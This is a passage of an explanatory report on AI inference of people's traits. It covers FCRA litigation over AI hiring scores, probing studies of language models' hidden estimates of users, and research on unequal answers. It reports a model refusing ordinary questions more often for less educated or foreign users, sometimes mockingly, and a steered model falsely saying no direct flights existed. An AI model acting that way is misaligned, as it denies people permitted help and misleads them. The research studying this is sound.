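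The case is now in the federal court in San Francisco. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described it in late April as still at the pleading stage, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as undecided on 1 October. At the pleading stage, the judge must assume the alleged facts are true, so Eightfold's denial that it scrapes social media shouldn't decide the motion.

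If Eightfold loses, the damages will depend on whether it broke the law wilfully. The Act provides $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of loss. For the employer's 1,000 applicants, that would total $100,000 to $1 million. A lawsuit is therefore more practical than it would be for the disparate-impact claims, which are worth about $170 a year per person. But in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't act wilfully if it relied on a reasonable but mistaken reading of an unclear statute. After *Zabriskie*, Eightfold can argue that its reading was reasonable. The California law's $10,000 minimum doesn't apply in class actions.

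### Accuracy when there is no record to check

Reporting agencies must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". This standard works well for facts that can be checked against a record, such as a conviction in a court file. No record contains a person's true cognitive ability, so the meaning of accuracy depends on which part of the score an applicant disputes.

Data errors are the easiest to prove. If the vendor scored posts by another person with the same name, the applicant can show that the account isn't theirs. Calculation errors are also provable, because the correct score is the one the vendor's own formula should have produced. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports a case in which consumers alleged that a coding error at a credit reporting agency had altered some scores for about three weeks in 2022. They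 didn't have to show that the correct scores would have predicted their borrowing better.

A score is much harder to dispute if the vendor calculated it correctly from the right posts. Suppose the vendor estimates an applicant's ability at 95, and a supervised test gives 120. The test is better evidence, but the gap doesn't show that the vendor did anything unusual. At a correlation of 0.39, about 28% of applicants would differ from their estimates by more than 15 points even if the model worked exactly as designed. Treating every such error as a violation of the accuracy rule would make the scores impossible to sell, while treating none as a violation would let vendors sell almost worthless scores.

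Federal appeals courts have tended to favour vendors on this issue. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), the court covering New York limited accuracy claims to errors that are objectively and readily verifiable. Most courts also require an applicant to show that their own report was inaccurate before asking whether the agency's procedures were reasonable. A court might therefore never consider whether a vendor had validated its model.

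Applicants have a better argument, because courts also treat a report as inaccurate if it is misleading enough to cause harm. A vendor that reports "ability: 84th percentile" when its best estimate of the person's ability is the 65th has arguably misled the employer. Anyone can check the difference using the vendor's own correlation between its scores and ability.

The other argument relies on the agency's duty to delete disputed information it can't verify. An applicant could say that a vendor with no test result can't verify its estimate of ability and must delete it. The vendor would answer that it only has to verify the posts and the arithmetic. If a court sided with the applicant, anyone could have their estimate removed by disputing it, and the product would be hard to sell.

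### What an applicant could learn, correct or stop

| | California privacy law | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | The score, on request; from 2027, notice before use and an explanation | That the employer may obtain a report, and a copy before rejection |
| Correct | Can ask, but the business may treat an estimate as subjective | Vendor must investigate and delete what it can't verify |
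| Stop | Can opt out of automated ranking, unless an exception applies | Can refuse permission, but the employer may then reject them |
| Enforce | State agency and attorney general | Federal and state officials, and applicants' own lawsuits |

The FCRA does more than California's privacy act for an applicant who suspects nothing, because the employer has to send the report without being asked. Applicants can also sue under the FCRA, whereas California allows private suits under its privacy act only for certain data breaches. Neither law requires proof that the score predicts job performance, though California's exception for hiring comes close to requiring it. Pauline Kim, a law professor whom Kulp interviewed, expects that the FCRA, even if it applies, will provide only limited transparency, probably not enough to make these systems fair.

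Californians usually can't combine their rights under the FCRA and the state's privacy act, because the act exempts activity that the FCRA regulates. A vendor that uses Eightfold's defence and persuades a court that it only runs software for each employer's internal use avoids the FCRA, but it then becomes that employer's service provider under California law. A service provider generally can't use one customer's applicant data to serve another, so the vendor would have to stop pooling data across employers.

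## Inference by AI assistants without the user's knowledge

An AI assistant can estimate its user's traits while doing another task, such as planning a holiday or correcting a letter, even if nobody asked for the estimate. By contrast, an employer that buys an ability score knows it has done so, and the vendor holds a record that an applicant or regulator can request.

Suppose the employer drops the score but puts a chatbot on its careers page. An applicant asks, in hesitant English, what starting salary to request. The chatbot's language model may base its answer partly on signs of the applicant's schooling or first language. If it does, the effect appears only in the wording and content of the answer, so the applicant has no score to request, correct or delete.

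This kind of covert inference needs two pieces of evidence: that assistants form such estimates, and that the estimates change what users get.

### Looking for the estimate inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. Like the models researchers fitted to Facebook Likes, it computes a weighted sum, but of activations instead of Likes. If a probe can predict users' education, the activations contain information about education.

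In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to predict a user's age, sex, education and social class. They lacked real conversations from users with known attributes, so they generated 13,900 by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users with assigned attributes. After each conversation, they added the start of a sentence about the attribute, such as the user's age, and trained the probe on Llama 2's activations at the last word. On conversations held out from training, the probes chose the right category 94% to 98% of the time.

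Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's activations would change its answers. They shifted the activations towards one category, such as "lower" social class, and asked 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and matched them to the intended categories in at least 93% of cases. In one test, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

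The accuracy figures are weak evidence. Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) trained an ordinary text classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using any language model's activations.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest category | Wording alone | Probes on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Sex | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
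| Social class | 33% | 96% | 97% |

The chatbots had instructions to make each conversation reflect the user's attribute, so the text already indicated the attribute. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that the model represents its user, but don't rule it out. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with shifted activations, which doesn't depend on the probes' accuracy. That experiment shows that the model's answers change when researchers shift its activations, but not that an ordinary conversation shifts them in the same way.

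In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They built pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, and ended each conversation with a request for five films. The conversations never stated the user's race, sex or age. Across five open models, cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations every time, while cues suggesting a White user never did.

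The more a cue changed the activations, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. For some models and attributes, removing the difference from the activations also suppressed the change in recommendations, which is good evidence that the activations influence the recommendations. But GPT-4o wrote these conversations too, with one cue in every message, and real users don't supply cues so regularly.

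Probes that work on obvious cues do badly on natural conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their attributes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a probe for Llama 3.1 scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on real chats. Probes trained on real chats scored about 0.7, but this measures how well they predicted the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, not whether those answers were true. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the model's estimate of a user's intentions made it more or less likely to refuse the same request.

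All these experiments used open models, most of them small. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release their models' activations, so outside researchers can't probe those models and can study only their answers.

### How accurate the estimates are in real conversations

The best test on real users suggests that models are poor at guessing people's demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described themselves in a survey. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, had to choose a category for each user based on one conversation. The table compares the percentage it got right with the percentage it would have got right by always choosing the most common group.

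| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

The model did no better than chance at inferring education, the attribute closest to cognitive ability, and did best on English proficiency. An assistant that adjusted its answers to a user's apparent ability would therefore probably respond more to fluency than to ability, as some essay-scoring models do.

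In a trial by Chen and colleagues, 19 people chatted with Llama 2 while a dashboard displayed the model's estimates of them. After six messages, the estimates of age, sex and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants were adults with degrees, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right more often, about 86% of the time, assuming none was over 64.

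A single conversation contains little information, but an assistant's provider may hold years of them. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 668 people, containing 62,090 chats. The participants took a personality test, and the researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort them into three levels of each Big Five trait.

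Accuracy varied by trait and type of conversation, and reached at most 61%, according to the news report *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). The model was particularly accurate on agreeableness and emotional stability, least accurate on conscientiousness, and more accurate with longer chat histories. Chats about relationships and personal reflection were especially revealing of extraversion, with accuracy 44% above the baseline. That gain is relative, so a baseline of one in three would rise to 48%.

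An accuracy of 61% is probably less impressive than it sounds. If each level held a third of the participants, and scores and traits followed bell curves, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, as high as the agreement between two personality questionnaires. But the levels were probably unequal in size, and if so, always guessing the most common one would also do well. With equal levels and bell curves, 48% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47, which is closer to what other researchers have found.

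The accuracy of these inferences also depends on how the assistant converses. Peters (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had a GPT-4 chatbot talk to people and then estimate their Big Five traits. The estimates correlated with questionnaires at 0.44 on average when the chatbot probed for relevant information, 0.22 when it made natural conversation, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. People found the probing version just as pleasant as the natural one. A provider could therefore make its assistant much better at profiling without users noticing.

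Neither project tested cognitive ability. School essays predicted it far better than they predicted personality-like traits, and chat histories might do the same, but nobody appears to have published the comparison. Many prompts are also pasted text or one-line commands, which give little evidence of how well the user can reason.

### Worse answers for some users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether a model's answers get worse when it has a description of a less educated or less fluent user. The researchers put a short biography, which varied the user's education, fluency in English and country, before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. About 1,000 were school science questions, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They compared the answers GPT-4, Claude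 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave with a biography to those each model gave without one.

All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama, and too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-4. Accuracy was generally lowest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

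Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, some of it in imitation broken English. It refused to answer questions on subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for others. The other two models hardly ever refused.

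The experiment shows that these models gave worse answers when told about the user, but not that they would have worked out the same facts from a conversation. The table above suggests that they often wouldn't. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, most of which a language model wrote, were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect.

Partial replications on newer models find a similar pattern but smaller differences. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put one-sentence self-descriptions before about 4,100 factual questions and tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Descriptions that implied a low reading level led to less accurate answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 varied less with the description than the older Sonnet 3 did, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

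Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, stored user profiles in the memory of 15 models and gave them a test of understanding emotions. The questions concerned other people, so the user's background was irrelevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with the profile of a privileged user and 77.4% with that of a disadvantaged one, so most of the drop came from adding a profile at all. The small model Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users. Irrelevant personal information seems to make models less accurate in general, and some models even less accurate when the user is disadvantaged.

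A user's wording can lower the quality of an assistant's answer even if the assistant never estimates the user's ability. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese speakers' requests into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Misspellings didn't carry over into the answers, but weak vocabulary and organisation did. Each extra point for one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A user at the bottom of the scale on one aspect would get answers up to about 0.4 points worse than a user at the top.

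The gaps between groups look small in realistic use. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of real conversations. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations in two individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

The main cause was the topic of the earlier conversation. Salary recommendations were higher for people who had discussed luxury travel and lower for those who had discussed budgets or looking for work. Younger users talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why their recommendations were slightly lower. Topic therefore worked as a proxy for age without the model estimating anyone's age. An applicant who asks an assistant for interview tips and later asks it what salary to request could be advised to ask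 for less as a result.

Controlled tests have demonstrated the harm of unequal answers, with large effects in some 2024 models and small ones in realistic conversations. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on the most capable assistants of late 2026, so the claim that they also treat users unequally is a projection.

### Inference about strangers and by personal agents

An assistant can also estimate the traits of people who have never used it. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from ordinary Reddit posts almost as accurately as human investigators. The posts didn't state these facts openly, so the models combined small clues, such as a local expression or a remark about a commute. A person could do the same, but only slowly.

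Newer models need less text, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that one text can be enough for leading models to identify its author. A model that can also search the web can look for the same person on other sites and check its guesses, so it may name the person instead of giving a probable age and city. A pseudonym therefore protects people less than most users assume. The ability to infer verifiable facts doesn't show that a model can measure a stranger's intelligence. The evidence for that is still the modest correlations from social media.

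Personal agents read a user's email and act through their accounts, which gives them more data about the user and more opportunities to infer cognitive ability. A mailbox contains school reports, medical appointments, bank alerts and messages written with care over many years. Earlier research on personality found that combining several kinds of data improved predictions more than adding more of the same kind, and an agent has several kinds. It also reads messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to this.

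An agent's choices can reveal what it has stored about its user, even if it never shows anyone the stored data. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) demonstrates this on four benchmarks and a complete personal agent. For example, a seller could learn something about a buyer's budget from the offers the buyer's agent accepts. Defences that made the agent's choices less revealing could also make it less useful, because it is meant to adapt to its user.

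### Persuasion and fraud

The fear is that an assistant, or someone using one, could tailor messages to a person's inferred weaknesses. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much more effective tailoring makes them.

- Matz and colleagues (2024) found, in experiments with 1,788 people, that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when it matched them to the reader's psychological profile.
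- Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the person, such as age, education and politics, but not clearly so without them.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages on 8,587 people. GPT-4's messages changed opinions, but those tailored to the reader did no better than its generic ones.
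- A 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and other colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, found that training and prompting a model to persuade mattered more than personalising its messages.

The larger trials found less benefit from tailoring than the smaller ones. Tailoring may help in a long conversation, where a model can adapt its arguments as it goes, but have a negligible effect in a single message.

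These researchers also gave the models facts that participants had reported about themselves, whereas a covert profiler would have only estimates. If the advantage of a tailored message grows in proportion to the trait, a profiler whose estimates correlate with the trait at 0.44 would keep less than half of the advantage. At 0.12, the figure for an ordinary assistant, the profiler would keep about an eighth.

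Fraud depends less on psychological traits. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link in emails that an AI system had personalised from public information, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The figure for a generic spam message was 12%, but that message was also more crudely written, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The personalised emails relied on knowledge of a person's work and interests, which a fraudster can use without estimating the recipient's intelligence.

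An ability estimate could help a fraudster choose targets, such as people with signs of cognitive decline. The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would cover some of these uses but is unlikely to deter criminals. Selecting victims by inferred ability is a projection, although effective personalised fraud is a demonstrated risk.

### Secret sorting

A company could use a model to estimate each user's cognitive ability from their conversations, store the estimate, and use it to decide which offers, prices or jobs that person sees. An employer could do the same with the questions applicants type into its careers chatbot. An applicant who asked about parking and holidays might think a 200-word transcript harmless.

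Such a system would be technically easy to build. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a tool that draws inferences about a person from up to 100 of their recent ChatGPT conversations. The inferences fall into several categories, one of which includes personality, values and cognitive style. The researchers built the tool to show people their own results, with their consent, but a company could use a similar one on its customers without asking them.

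Nobody appears to have documented an AI assistant provider secretly ranking its users by inferred ability, and the weak results from ordinary chats suggest that such rankings would be poor. A company could still use poor rankings, as companies did with hiring tools that gave unstable personality scores. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because the people affected would have no rejection letter or changed price to compare with anyone else's. Researchers could test for secret ranking from outside by asking the same question from many accounts with different histories, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with open models.

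### Rules against profiling

Providers' terms forbid some of this inference. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar customers from classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. The vendor in the hiring example would break that rule if it asked an OpenAI model to rate applicants based on their holiday posts.

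The rule is hard to enforce because a request to summarise a candidate's writing looks much like a request to judge the candidate. Models also don't reliably refuse. Kimi K2.6 chose categories for the users in 93% of the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues gave it, and it refused mostly when the subject was controversial. Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, where no provider sees the request. And a rule for customers doesn't cover the estimates a model forms while answering.

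### Showing users the estimate

Chen and colleagues built their dashboard as a safeguard. It displays the model's current estimate of the user's age, sex, education and social class beside the chat, and lets the user change it and get a new answer. The 19 participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, and nearly half found biased responses by changing the settings. One woman got better answers after setting her sex to male. Another participant, who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, got an eight-day one after setting social class to low.

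The dashboard also had drawbacks for users. Five people said seeing the estimates was uncomfortable. The estimates were also less accurate for women (59%, averaged over the whole conversation) than for men (70%), so women had more to correct. Seeing an estimate of one's cognitive ability would be harder to bear than seeing a wrong guess at one's age, and the estimate would be harder to correct, since few people have a recent test result to hand.

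A dashboard also has to display what influences the answers. Garg's finding does not settle whether Chen and colleagues' probes read the model's estimate of the user or just the user's wording. In one case the display matched the model's behaviour although it was wrong about the person, showing a man as female while the chatbot suggested dresses. But if the topic of conversation causes most of the differences in advice, a panel showing age and sex would omit the main cause.

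### Age prediction

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18, and it discloses that it does so. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, patterns of use, and the user's stated age. Accounts it judges to belong to minors get more restrictions on sensitive content. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age through an outside company, for example with a selfie.

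Errors are unavoidable at this scale. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, a system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. Those adults would have to hand over more personal data to correct an inference they never asked for.

Age prediction is nevertheless much easier to defend than ability prediction. It has a stated protective purpose, users can find out about it, and a document can prove their age. An inferred ability score can't be verified that way, even if the company fully discloses it. Disclosure also helps only people who read it, and a provider has nothing specific to disclose if its assistant adjusts to users' apparent schooling without anyone having intended it.

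### Hiding or removing the signal

Users can try to hide personal attributes from a model by rewriting their messages. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), they leave out details, make them more general or add ambiguity. Software that strips names and addresses doesn't help much, because it detects what people type, not what a model could infer from it. Rewriting a message with AI removes much of the writer's style but little of the topic. Someone who asks about pregnancy symptoms, for example, can't hide the relevant fact and still get a useful answer.

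Rewriting requests could do more for people who write in a second language. If weak vocabulary and organisation in a request lower the quality of the answer, an assistant could first restate the request in fluent English and then answer that version. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this would close some of the gap in answer quality, provided the restatement kept the meaning.

Developers can also act on the model itself, and they have three main options.

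The easiest remedy is to tell a model to ignore the user's characteristics. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that this worked only for political questions, and in Yan and colleagues' experiments it sometimes increased stereotyping.

Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples of answers that set aside irrelevant personal details. In one model, the gap between privileged and disadvantaged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. In the other, a 5.5-point gap favouring privileged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

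In Yan and colleagues' tests, editing a model's activations to remove the signal for a demographic cue worked as well as or better than instructions and left general performance largely intact. But removing one attribute's influence without disturbing the others worked only for some models and attributes. When Holmov and colleagues edited Llama 3.1's estimate of one attribute, the model's answers about that attribute changed 78% of the time, but its answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

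Only a company with access to a model's internals can edit them, and it has mixed incentives to do so. The signal that makes an assistant talk down to some users also lets it explain a contract in plain words to someone who needs that, and many users would complain if it stopped giving such explanations.
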